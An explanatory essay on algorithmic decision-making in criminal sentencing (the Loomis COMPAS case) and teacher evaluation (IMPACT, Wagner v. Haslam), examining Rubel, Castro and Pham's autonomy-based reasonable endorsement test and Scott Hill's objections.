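# Human control over automated decisions in criminal sentencing, teacher evaluation and news feeds

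## Automated decisions and the case of Eric Loomis

Automated decision-making is the use of algorithms to settle questions about people that officials and managers used to settle themselves, such as how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, whether a teacher keeps her job, or which posts a reader sees first. An algorithm is any explicit set of instructions for solving a problem, including a recipe or the method for long division. The algorithms that courts and school districts buy are parts of larger systems of software, records, staff and rules. Courts and districts have reasonable grounds for buying them, because human decision-makers have limited knowledge, carry biases and sometimes act arbitrarily, and a method that treats every file the same way could somewhat reduce these problems.

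Much of the public argument has been about whether these systems are accurate or biased. Another question is whether people should keep control of the decisions, and what exactly goes wrong if they give it up. In *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, the opening part of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) look for the answer in autonomy, a person's capacity to form their own values and live by them, in conditions that allow it.

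Four kinds of case come up repeatedly. Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on a value-added model, a statistical method that estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores. Police forces have used crime-forecasting software to decide where to send officers. Facebook and other social media companies automatically order the posts in a user's feed, usually by how likely the user is to respond to them. In 2013, a judge in La Crosse, Wisconsin, sentenced Eric Loomis after reading a computer-generated estimate of his risk of reoffending.

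### From score to decision

The tool in the Loomis case was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk assessment sold by Northpointe (now equivant). It estimates statistically how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court. Its scale for missing court is one example of how a person's record leads to a decision.

According to the company's guide, *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), the inputs are mostly earlier failures to appear, current charges of the same kind and unstable housing. From these the software produces a prediction, a score from 1 to 10 that ranks the person against a "norm group" of other offenders. The company's thresholds count 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Finally, an official acts by releasing the person, detaining them or ordering closer supervision. The prediction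 doesn't determine where the thresholds go or what the official should do when a score crosses one. If the company lowered the threshold for "high" from 8 to 7, about a tenth of the norm group would become high risk without any change in their records.

New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied the COMPAS recidivism scale on probation cases and found that 9.1 per cent of people with a score of 1 had a later arrest, against 64.1 per cent of those with a score of 10. A score of 8 therefore does not mean an 80 per cent chance of rearrest. In the high-risk band as a whole, 53.8 per cent were rearrested, so nearly half had no new arrest. The scale's overall accuracy was 0.71 on a standard measure, which means that if one picks at random a person with a new arrest and a person without, the rearrested person has the higher score about 71 per cent of the time, compared with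 50 per cent by chance.

An algorithm provides decision support when an official receives its score and makes the decision. A decision is automated when the algorithm makes it, or largely settles it, without a human weighing the case. Rubel and colleagues use "automated decision systems" for the whole range, but the narrower usage distinguishes decisions that a person weighed from those that no one did. Feed ranking is at the automated end because no employee reviews the order of a user's posts, whereas a judge sentenced Loomis.

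The line between the two is blurry in practice. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's opinion for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites guidance from the state's corrections department, which expected its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. Staff would then leave about nine scores in ten unchanged, but the percentage doesn't show whether they weigh those scores or accept them without scrutiny.

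### The shooting, the plea and the sentence

According to Rubel and colleagues, shortly after 2 a.m. on 11 February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice into a house in La Crosse from a stolen car. Soon afterwards, Vang and Loomis crashed the car into a snowbank and ran, and the police caught them. The state believed that Loomis was the driver during the shooting. It charged him, as a repeat offender, with five counts: recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, operating a vehicle without the owner's consent, and two firearms offences.

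Loomis always maintained that he had driven the car only after the shooting. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, his appeal lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), wrote that by Loomis's account the two men had gone to Wal-Mart for food, Vang had then left Loomis's apartment, and about fifteen minutes later Vang had come back and asked for a ride. DNA on the gun did not match Loomis, and he had no gunpowder residue on him.

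In May 2013 Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing and to operating the car without consent. The state dropped the other three counts but had them "read in", a Wisconsin practice that lets a judge consider dismissed charges when choosing a sentence within the maximum for the admitted ones, which here was seventeen and a half years. The trial judge, Scott Horne, did not believe Loomis's account and treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor, which gave him a reason for a heavy sentence that was unrelated to software.

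Before sentencing, a corrections agent prepared a presentence report and attached a COMPAS assessment. Judges rely heavily on the presentence report for background when a defendant has pleaded guilty. COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce a list of needs, such as help with housing, work or drug use, and a chart of three risk scores from 1 to 10. The scores cover the risk of offending before trial, reoffending at all, and offending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The 21 questions and answers in the report included twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole.

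Accounts differ on which factors affected the bars. Rubel and colleagues list a wide range, including employment, housing and community ties. The defence's expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that only age at first offence, current age and criminal history counted towards the two recidivism bars. Bradley, working from Northpointe's guide, described the bars as based mainly on criminal history and partly on criminal associates and drug use. Nobody in the courtroom could tell which factors counted, because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.

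The agent had warned in the presentence report that the scores were for choosing treatment and supervision, not for deciding whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. At the hearing in August the prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment tools.

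Horne sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six in prison and five under extended supervision, meaning supervised release after prison. According to a footnote in the opinion, Horne imposed two years of prison and two of supervision for fleeing, and a consecutive term of four years of prison and three of supervision for the car. Published accounts give different figures. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that had investigated COMPAS, reported six years in prison, which is correct for that part of the sentence, plus two and a half for a parole violation. Rubel and colleagues give sixteen and a half years, but the paragraph they cite gives a maximum of seventeen and a half and doesn't mention sixteen and a half.

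### Three complaints about due process

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the state takes away a person's liberty. Horne refused. He said he had used the scores only to corroborate what he already thought, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The court of appeals sent the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court without deciding it. On 13 July 2016 the justices unanimously upheld Horne's refusal, with two concurring opinions.

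Loomis's complaint about secrecy rested on a defendant's right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had overturned a death sentence because the judge relied partly on a confidential report that the defendant had no chance to answer. Loomis argued that his position was similar, since he could see his scores but not how the software had produced them. Bradley replied that he had the same document as the judge, could check the 21 answers for mistakes, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. This is a good answer about the inputs, but it does little for a defendant whose answers are all correct and who suspects that the formula weighs them badly. Bradley conceded that Loomis could not review how the formula weighed them. She also reported mixed evidence on accuracy. The New York study was favourable, a 2007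 review for California's prisons found little evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, a 2010 California study found it reliable overall but not on violence, and Wisconsin had not yet completed its own validation study.

Wisconsin defendants also have a right to an individualised sentence, and Loomis objected that COMPAS bases its predictions on groups. Thompson compared it to car insurance, where a company charges teenage boys with poor grades more because such drivers crash more often as a class. He also argued that if courts convicted 95 per cent of the defendants who went to trial, it would be absurd to tell the next defendant that he was 95 per cent likely to be guilty and skip the trial. Bradley accepted that the scores rest on group data, and gave an example from the corrections department in which a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing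 on supervision scores medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. She wrote that it would raise due process problems if a score like that determined the sentence, but that a judge who considers it along with everything else has more information about the defendant and remains free to disagree with the score.

Loomis's last complaint concerned gender. Wisconsin's courts may not sentence a man more harshly for being a man, and COMPAS takes sex into account. Loomis said that the formula counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that the software only compared men with other men. Bradley did not think she had to decide who was right. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both, and in her view this accuracy served defendants as well as courts. She added that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on his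 gender. That was difficult to prove without access to the formula, and the court of appeals had already found it hard to see how Loomis could explain the tool's treatment of gender.

### The limits, the warnings and the concurrences

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but limited how they may use them. A judge may not use the scores to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Within these limits, a judge may use the scores as one relevant factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, in judging whether supervision would work, and in setting its conditions.

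These rules are hard to reconcile, because a judge who decides that a defendant cannot safely be supervised in the community will very often send him to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a criminal law scholar at Vanderbilt, praised the opinion's sophistication to ProPublica, but he also pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

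Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now carry five written cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and computes scores.
- The scores rest on group data and can pick out high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
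- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, no one has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack concurred to stress that a judge may *consider* COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other things, but may not *rely* on it, meaning depend on it. She thought the majority had used the two terms interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to set out on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any such tool and its relevance to the defendant. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, and that they had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief in which Northpointe offered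 to discuss it. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. In a footnote, she gives New York's 0.71 as "71% accuracy", which is a different quantity.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubted that the cautions would change much. They do not tell judges how strong the criticisms are, so judges cannot know how far to discount a score. The comment also cited anchoring, people's tendency to pull their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even if it has little basis. A judge could add months to a sentence this way without noticing.

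### Harm and wrong

That last possibility bears on Horne's claim that the scores made no difference. He made it about seventeen months after the sentencing, in defence of his decision, and people are unreliable judges of what they would have done without a piece of information. The court of appeals thought that he had relied on COMPAS, and noted that the state had stopped arguing otherwise. After the supreme court's ruling, Horne told the La Crosse station WIZM (2016) that COMPAS was a valuable tool for judging future risk, which fits poorly with his claim. Still, he may well have been right about this sentence. Loomis had a long record, and Horne believed that he had driven the car in a shooting. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged at oral argument that he would not be challenging the sentence if it had not referred to COMPAS.

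Rubel and colleagues grant that it is plausible the scores did Loomis no harm, and that because he is white, he probably did not suffer from the disadvantage the tool appears to impose on Black defendants. They still hold that the court wronged him.

Harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging them means treating them in a way they have a claim not to be treated. The two often go together, but either can happen without the other. A teacher who misses a bonus after a fair and accurate review is harmed but not wronged. If a judge tosses a coin to choose a sentence and happens to land on the one she would have reached by careful thought, the defendant is no worse off, but she has still wronged him.

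The ruling does not settle that complaint either. The justices decided whether Wisconsin had respected Loomis's legal right to due process. He brought no equal protection claim, so they did not rule on whether COMPAS's use of gender would survive one. Whether he had a moral claim against this way of deciding is a separate question, since a practice can be lawful and still treat people badly, and what the law ought to allow is partly a moral question.

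If Loomis's sentence would have been the same, his grievance must be about how the court reached it, not its length. Another defendant might get three low risk scores from the same secret formula and receive probation partly because of them. He would have no wish to complain, but anyone who thinks the court wronged Loomis has to decide whether it would be wronging that man too.

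## Autonomy and the test of reasonable endorsement

Rubel and colleagues think autonomy can explain how a court wrongs someone without harming him. Their explanation would have to apply to both Loomis and the defendant with three low scores.

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy, or self-government, depends only on a person's psychology or also on her circumstances. Rubel and colleagues combine an account of each type.

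John Christman gives a psychological account of autonomy that requires procedural independence, which consists of competence and authenticity. A person is competent if she has some basic values, can form intentions that put them into effect, and can reflect critically on them. Her values are authentic if she would not feel alienated from them after thinking over a long period about them and how she came to have them. Feeling alienated here means finding the values incompatible with who she takes herself to be. Christman places no limits on what the values are, so a nun and a professional gambler could both be autonomous.

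Marina Oshana thinks this leaves out whether a person has the power to run her own life. She describes a woman who has chosen to be the "angel of the house". The woman defers to her husband on every important decision, has no say over money, and has no skills or connections that would let her leave. She has thought about this life and finds it fulfilling. Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because other people control how she lives. Oshana also describes a successful, well-educated professional who longs for that kind of marriage and feels alienated from her own independence. Oshana considers this woman autonomous because she has the power to run her life, even if she dislikes how she is running it.

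The angel of the house lacks substantive independence. This kind of independence consists of social conditions, such as enough security not to depend on someone else's goodwill, a range of worthwhile options, some financial self-sufficiency, and freedom from reprisal for holding values that powerful people dislike.

Rubel and colleagues include both kinds of independence in their account. They treat authenticity as evidence rather than a strict requirement, because people who feel alienated from their own preferences have often formed them under bad conditions. They argue that Christman and Oshana mostly agree about who has suffered a wrong, even when they explain it differently. This seems to overlook some cases. Oshana holds that a monk who hands control of his life to his order has lost his autonomy even if he chose to do so freely, while Christman could say that nothing has gone wrong.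 But the disagreement matters little for defendants and teachers, who did not choose the systems that score them.

People can have the capacity for self-government without being able to use it, as hostages and prisoners do. Moral claims attach to the capacity, so people keep those claims even when they have very little room to act. Limits on autonomy differ in scope. An employer who ignores a worker's requests for different projects restricts one part of her life, whereas a prison sentence restricts nearly all of it.

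### Freedom, welfare and privacy

Autonomy differs from freedom. In one common sense, people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want. Suppose an employer falsely tells an employee that the company will fail unless he works unpaid hours. He wants to save the company, so he stays late. Nobody has stopped him from doing what he wants, but his choice is not autonomous because he based it on a lie. Philip Pettit's republican conception of freedom is closer to autonomy. On that view, a person is unfree whenever someone else has arbitrary power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. Oshana draws on this idea in her account of substantive independence. But the absence of domination is not enough for autonomy, since a person whom nobody dominates may have values that she would disown if she thought about them.

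Welfare is different again. A kind lie can leave someone better off while taking away her chance to understand her own situation.

Privacy concerns what other people know about someone and how they learned it. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how old a defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent or sibling has ever been in prison. He could object that these questions invade his privacy even if the answers had no effect on his sentence. If his sentence depended on his parents' divorce, he could also object on grounds of autonomy, in the sense used here, even if the divorce were a matter of public record.

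### How algorithms bear on autonomy

An algorithm affects autonomy most directly by shaping what people want or believe, as a news feed may do when it selects what they read. An institution can also limit autonomy by withholding what people need to act. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life. A teacher who does not know what determines her score cannot work to raise it, so secrecy limits her practical agency. Even if she has already lost her job and can do nothing about it, she may want to know whether the score meant anything, and secrecy then limits her cognitive agency.

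An institution can also judge people by standards that they could not accept. The reasonable endorsement test is designed for this kind of wrong, which need not reduce anyone's autonomy. A teacher who misses a bonus because of a meaningless score can still form her own values and live by them. Rubel and colleagues say that the teacher evaluation and sentencing systems do not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and do not obviously undermine their substantive independence. They claim instead that people's capacity for autonomy gives them a right to certain treatment.

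### The argument in steps

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, argue from this capacity to limits on the systems that courts and employers may use. Their argument has four premises:

1. Other people owe respect to anyone who is capable of autonomy.
2. Respecting people requires acting towards them only in ways that principles they could all reasonably endorse would allow.
3. Nobody could reasonably endorse a principle that allows high-stakes decisions by a system that is unreliable, that scores people on things for which they are not responsible, or that places unjustified burdens on some people relative to others.
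4. Some courts and school districts use systems of this kind.

It follows that those courts and districts act wrongly, including in cases where nobody ends up worse off.

The book gives two defences of the first premise. The first, from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, is that each of us treats our own capacity to decide what matters as a source of value, and if that capacity itself has value, it must have value in other people too. An egoist could reply that he values his own life going as he chooses, and that this doesn't commit him to valuing the same for anyone else. The second defence, which a utilitarian such as John Stuart Mill could give, is that people generally know how to pursue what they value, and being able to do so is part of a good life, so anyone who cares about welfare has reason to respect autonomy. That reason becomes weaker if an algorithm can predict better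 than a person can what will be good for her. Neither defence is conclusive, and Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that their project assumes autonomy has value. The assumption is fairly safe, since few people on either side of the debate over sentencing software would deny it.

### From respect to endorsement

The second premise is more controversial. It draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to someone else's ends, and that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. Derek Parfit tried to make both ideas more precise. He interpreted the first as ruling out treatment to which people could not rationally consent. He reconstructed the second as a version of the Golden Rule, in which we ask how we would be willing to be treated if we were going to occupy everyone's position in turn.

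John Rawls contributed the idea of reasonableness. He asked what basic rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. The people choosing must be rational, meaning they have aims and can reason about how to achieve them. They must also be reasonable, meaning they will keep to fair terms of cooperation as long as others do. A defendant who would accept only rules under which he goes free may be rational, but his refusal of all other rules is unreasonable, so it does not count against them.

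T. M. Scanlon's version is the closest to the test. He holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how the burdens on different people compare. If a rule is hard on me, but every alternative would be at least as hard on someone else, I cannot reasonably reject it.

Rubel and colleagues replace Scanlon's "could not reasonably reject" with "could reasonably endorse". On their account, people can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because they accept it as a fair term of cooperation. Rubel and colleagues say their wording serves a similar purpose to Scanlon's, and they expect the different theories to agree about the cases that interest them.

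The two wordings can give different results, though. The teachers in a district might all be so devoted to their pupils that they would risk their jobs under a crude scoring system if it helped the pupils even slightly. Each teacher could reasonably endorse that system because it fits her values, but she could also reasonably reject it because she would be giving up far more than the pupils would gain. Read literally, the endorsement test lets the district take advantage of the teachers' generosity, whereas Scanlon's principle does not. The test therefore works better if "reasonably" includes his comparison of burdens.

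The test may also be circular. The book leaves fairness off its list of criteria because it concludes that a system is fair from the fact that everyone could reasonably endorse it. Fairness therefore cannot be used to decide whether they could endorse it. But the account of endorsement already mentions "fair terms" of cooperation. The best solution is probably to define fair terms as Rawls does, as the terms people would choose without knowing their own position, since this definition does not assume that any particular algorithm is fair or unfair.

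### The four criteria

A reliable system is consistently accurate, though not necessarily infallible. Teachers trained to educate children, so they can endorse a system that identifies colleagues who are failing to do so. They have much less reason to endorse one that often identifies the wrong people.

Responsibility matters even when a measurement is accurate. Rubel and colleagues imagine two teachers whose pupils really have learned little. One did not assign suitable work, and the other had a classroom without air conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her low score. The book extends the criterion to things that people could do but that no one should demand of them. A teacher might be able to raise scores by bringing snacks to every class or repairing the air conditioner herself, but she should not lose her job for failing to do so. The book gives no general account of what counts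 as a reasonable demand, because this varies too much between settings.

Stakes are what a person stands to lose. If a district sent teachers their value-added scores privately and used them for nothing else, teachers might accept the scores even if they were often wrong. They could reasonably demand more accuracy once bonuses, promotions or jobs depended on the scores. In a footnote to the 2020 article, Rubel and colleagues say that using an algorithm is morally problematic if it fails on any of these criteria. That can't be quite right, because in their own example private feedback is acceptable even though the scores are unreliable. High stakes are also not a fault in themselves, because that would make every murder trial objectionable. It makes more sense to say that the stakes determine how well a system must do on the other criteria.

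The article presented these three criteria as a non-exhaustive list. The book adds relative burden, meaning how heavily a system burdens some people compared with others. A burden counts against a system if it is arbitrary, as when a test gives English teachers lower scores than other teachers for no reason connected with their work. It also counts if it reflects a distinction that no one can justify morally, as it would if small children responded less well to male teachers and a school marked those men down for it. A burden also counts if it compounds a disadvantage that a group already has, such as poverty or racial discrimination.

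To show that relative burden is a separate criterion, Rubel and colleagues compare two imaginary risk assessments. The first wrongly labels Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, because the police search Black people more often. The second makes this mistake equally often for both groups, at the higher of the two rates. The second tool is therefore worse for white defendants and no better for Black ones, yet it seems less objectionable. They conclude that the first tool must be wrong because of how it distributes its burdens. However, the police discriminate only in the first case, so part of what seems wrong may be the policing. One would have to hold the policing constant to find out how much the uneven errors matter on their own.

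The responsibility criterion needs the most qualification. Hospitals see the most seriously ill emergency patients first. Lives can be at stake, and most patients are not responsible for their illnesses, but nearly everyone could endorse the practice. Rubel and colleagues accept in another footnote that a teacher could reasonably endorse a system under which she loses her job because the local population has shrunk. Elsewhere they say that a system becomes harder to endorse as it relies more on factors outside people's control, which is a weaker claim than the third premise suggests. The criterion seems most convincing when a decision punishes people, rewards them or judges their work. A sentencing court punishes, but it may also be trying to prevent future crime, so applying the criterion to risk scores requires further argument.

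The fourth premise is a factual claim about particular systems and how people use them, so the same software can pass in one setting and fail in another. Rubel and colleagues think a defendant could more plausibly endorse using COMPAS to choose treatment or supervision, for which Northpointe designed it, than using it to influence a prison sentence. They consider the tool moderately reliable, so their case against its use in sentencing rests more on responsibility, stakes and relative burden than on its reliability.

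On these premises, the test applies to everyone who is subject to a principle. If other defendants could not reasonably endorse sentencing by COMPAS, the court acts wrongly when it sentences the defendant with low scores that way, even though he benefits. This does not give him every complaint against the tool. Rubel and colleagues say that Loomis has no personal complaint about the burden on Black defendants, although that burden is one reason some defendants could not endorse COMPAS. But the low-scoring defendant has as much claim as Loomis to a sentence that does not depend on his parents' divorce, though he has little reason to press it.

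### Scott Hill's objection

The philosopher Scott Hill agrees with nearly all of the book's criticisms of these systems, but he thinks the argument doesn't need autonomy. The criticisms all come from the four criteria, which people with quite different moral theories can accept. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, will object to basing high-stakes decisions on unreliable scores because such decisions turn out badly. Virtue ethicists, who ask what good character requires, will object that making decisions this way neither shows nor encourages virtue. Hill therefore proposes a convergence test, under which using an algorithm is impermissible if every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is. The test doesn't require anyone to decide which theory is true.

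He also gives a counterexample to the endorsement test. In it, an AI looks after the few human survivors of a nuclear war, but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. It would still be permissible for one survivor to hug another. Yet they could not all reasonably endorse any principle that permits hugging, because their agreement would get them killed.

The counterexample is less damaging than it looks. The survivors have a strong reason not to *hold* a shared principle, but that reason has no bearing on whether the principle is good. If someone offered me a fortune to believe that the earth is flat, I would have a reason to try to believe it but no evidence that it was true. We can restrict the test to reasons about what a principle permits and how it affects people. Hill himself does not think the counterexample prevents anyone from using the test in ordinary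 cases. Similarly, astronomers can use general relativity to predict the movements of planets even though it fails for very small objects.

His point about convergence is stronger. A school board does not need a theory of autonomy to decide whether to fire teachers based on unreliable scores, and the book's case against such a policy would hold even if its moral theory were false. This makes the criteria more useful, since people can apply them without first settling a dispute in moral philosophy.

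The convergence is less complete than Hill suggests. Suppose a scoring system causes a district to fire twenty good teachers by mistake but slightly improves the education of fifty thousand children. A consequentialist may well approve if the children's small gains add up to more than the teachers' losses. On the view Rubel and colleagues take from Scanlon, each teacher can compare her loss with any one child's gain, and the children's total gain does not automatically defeat her complaint.

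The theories can also disagree about Loomis. If his sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, a consequentialist can criticise the general practice of using such scores but would struggle to say how the court wronged Loomis himself. A virtue ethicist can argue that a judge who trusts a score he cannot examine may be careless even when he reaches the right sentence. Autonomy is therefore not the only possible explanation of a wrong without a harm, but it does explain why the wrong is against Loomis and not only a defect in the judge. Hill's test doesn't settle a case when plausible theories disagree, which is when a court or a school board most needs an answer.

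### The human alternative

Hill's consequentialist also needs to know what would happen without the algorithm. If unaided judges make more mistakes than judges with COMPAS, then using COMPAS may have better consequences despite its faults. The endorsement test has the same problem, since as worded it does not mention any alternative.

Scanlon's comparison of burdens suggests that the four criteria are better used to compare the available sentencing methods than as fixed standards. A defendant cannot reasonably refuse a method if all the others are at least as bad for somebody else. Fixed standards would rule out every method if both the algorithm and the judges fell short, and courts have to sentence people somehow. Rubel and colleagues seem to accept something like the comparative reading when they discuss their even-handed risk assessment. They grant that it will label some harmless people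 high risk, and say that this is unavoidable unless we give up pretrial risk assessment or become clairvoyant.

The comparison will not always have a clear winner. Suppose head teachers wrongly rate fifteen good teachers across a city as ineffective, while an algorithm wrongly rates only ten, all in the city's poorest schools. The algorithm does better on reliability and worse on relative burden, and the book gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The district could also collect better evidence, or lower the stakes by offering teachers with low ratings training instead of firing them. If the district could easily do better than both the head teachers and the algorithm, showing that the algorithm is better than the head teachers does not establish that teachers could reasonably endorse it.

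Human decisions can fail. From 2004 to 2012, police officers in New York City, using their own judgement, made more than 4.4 million street stops, of which about 6 per cent led to an arrest and another 6 per cent to a summons. About 83 per cent of the people they stopped were Black or Hispanic, while these groups made up 52 per cent of the city's population. Rubel and colleagues use the stops to illustrate a loss of substantive independence, because residents could go about their lives undisturbed only if the police chose to let them.

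An algorithm, however, could pass the test with no human involved. A speed camera that automatically issues small fines can be very accurate, and it penalises drivers for something they control. As long as the city does not put all of its cameras in poor neighbourhoods, drivers could reasonably endorse the system even if no official reviews the photographs. Passing the test would not be enough to make the system morally permissible, since Rubel and colleagues regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient. They discuss secrecy separately, for instance, and a driver might have a claim to see the evidence.

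The test therefore gives people a reason to object to bad systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. A human reviewer helps if she corrects errors or notices circumstances that the software ignores, but the four criteria do not require her presence for its own sake. Someone who thinks a judge must always weigh a prison sentence, however good the software becomes, needs a further premise, such as that no defendant could reasonably endorse losing his liberty unless another person has considered his case.

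## Teacher evaluation: firing by value-added score

Raw test scores are a poor measure of a teacher, because pupils arrive knowing very different amounts. A value-added model is meant to correct for this by comparing the progress of a teacher's pupils with that of similar pupils elsewhere. Whether a teacher could reasonably endorse being fired over the result depends partly on how often it is wrong, which simple arithmetic can roughly estimate.

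### How the model works

The software first predicts each pupil's score on this year's test, mainly from scores in earlier years. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual score and averages these differences over the class. If a teacher's pupils score on average 0.30 standard deviations below their predictions, her raw result is −0.30. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two-thirds of pupils usually score within one standard deviation of the average.

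Part of this result is luck. Some pupils slept badly before the test and others guessed well, and in a class of 25 the good and bad luck rarely cancel out exactly. The last step therefore shrinks the raw result towards zero, the value for an average teacher. How much it should shrink depends on the reliability of the class average, meaning the share of its variation that comes from real differences between teachers:

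reliability = teacher variance ÷ (teacher variance + pupil variance ÷ number of pupils)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Real models are more complicated and usually estimate everything in a single regression, as the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) explains. They face the same problem of separating teachers' effects from noise.

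Suppose, using invented numbers, that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, the noise in one pupil's score has a standard deviation of 0.8, and each class has 25 pupils. The teacher variance is 0.0225 and the noise variance of the class average is 0.64 ÷ 25, or 0.0256, so the reliability is about 0.47. The model would shrink the teacher's estimate from −0.30 to −0.14. With only ten pupils, the reliability would fall to 0.26 and her estimate would shrink to −0.08. With three years of classes of 25, the reliability would rise to about 0.73.

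Now suppose that a district with 1,000 such teachers dismisses the 5 per cent with the lowest scores. If true effects and noise both follow the usual bell curve, the results are roughly these:

| The 50 lowest-scoring teachers | One year of scores | Three years of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly among the 50 least effective | 19 | 28 |
| Not among the 50 least effective | 31 | 22 |
| Better than the average teacher | 1 or 2 | Almost none |
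| Average true effect | −0.21 | −0.26 |

If the district uses one year of scores, most of the teachers it dismisses are not among the 50 worst, and 31 of the 50 worst keep their jobs. The scores are still useful, because nearly all of the dismissed teachers are below average. If the district could replace them with average teachers, the pupils in those classes would gain about a fifth of a standard deviation.

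This example includes only noise, but a model can also be biased. Gifted pupils and pupils with disabilities may make smaller test gains no matter how good their teachers are, and a model that does not account for this will underrate those teachers every year. Adding more years of data reduces noise but does not correct this bias.

### IMPACT in Washington, DC

In 2007 Washington, DC, set out to improve its public schools. To find and remove ineffective teachers, it adopted an evaluation system called IMPACT, which combined value-added scores with classroom observations. The city fired roughly the bottom 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. The system was attractive because a teacher could no longer protect herself by being on good terms with her principal.

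The two parts of the score could differ sharply. Alyson Perschke, who taught fourth grade, did so well in her observations that her evaluators asked to film her as a model for others. Her value-added score that year pulled her overall rating down to average. One case doesn't show which measure was wrong, because a teacher can impress observers without raising test scores.

Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse IMPACT. The stakes were high, since a low score could end a career. They also point to factors outside teachers' control, such as pupils' poverty, illness, bullying and undiagnosed learning disabilities. In Ward 8, the city's poorest, 88 per cent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in Ward 3, the wealthiest. The model partly allows for these hardships, because a child whose score they lowered last year also gets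 a lower prediction this year. It cannot allow for hardship that slows the child's progress between tests, such as an eviction in the middle of winter.

On reliability, they cite the American Statistical Association's estimate that teachers account for about 1 to 14 per cent of the variability in test scores. A low percentage does not by itself make the scores unreliable. In the worked example, teachers account for only about 2 per cent of the variation between individual pupils, yet averaging over 25 pupils raises the reliability to 0.47. The Association also cautions against taking its estimate to mean that teachers have little effect. Its warning that scores have large standard errors, even with several years of data, is more relevant to whether a district should fire teachers over them.

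The evidence on relative burden is harder to interpret. IMPACT rated fewer teachers as high-performing in Ward 8 than in Ward 3, and teachers from minority groups tended to work in the poorest wards. If the scores were biased against teachers of poor children, the system added to an existing disadvantage. But the city's most effective teachers may also have preferred to work in wealthier schools, which would produce the same gap without any bias. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether teachers' scores fell when they moved to poorer schools.

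### Wagner v. Haslam

Tennessee had a more basic problem because its tests did not cover what many of its teachers taught. A 2010 law required student growth to count in every teacher's evaluation, usually measured by the state's value-added model, TVAAS. According to the State of Tennessee's *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation in Tennessee*, only about 48 per cent of teachers with complete data had an individual growth score in 2013–14. Most of the others received a school-wide score.

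Theresa Wagner taught physical education at a Nashville middle school, and Jennifer Braeuner taught art at a middle school in Anderson County. Both had received the top overall rating of 5 two years in a row. In 2013–14 the school-wide score at each school fell from 5 to 1. Their observers still rated them highly, but their overall ratings dropped to 3. Wagner lost her chance of a bonus, and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure.

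They sued, together with three teachers' associations, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), Judge Aleta Trauger took their allegations as true, as judges do when ruling on a motion to dismiss. She still dismissed every claim except those against Anderson County's school board, which had not joined the motions. The policy did not burden a fundamental right or single out a protected group, so the Constitution required only a "rational basis", meaning any conceivable link between the policy and a legitimate aim. Trauger found several such links. A good gym teacher might make pupils healthier and more attentive in other lessons, and a shared score might encourage teachers to help the whole school. She wrote that it would be irrational, however, to rate Tennessee's teachers on the scores of pupils in Arizona or the record of the Nashville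 Sounds baseball team.

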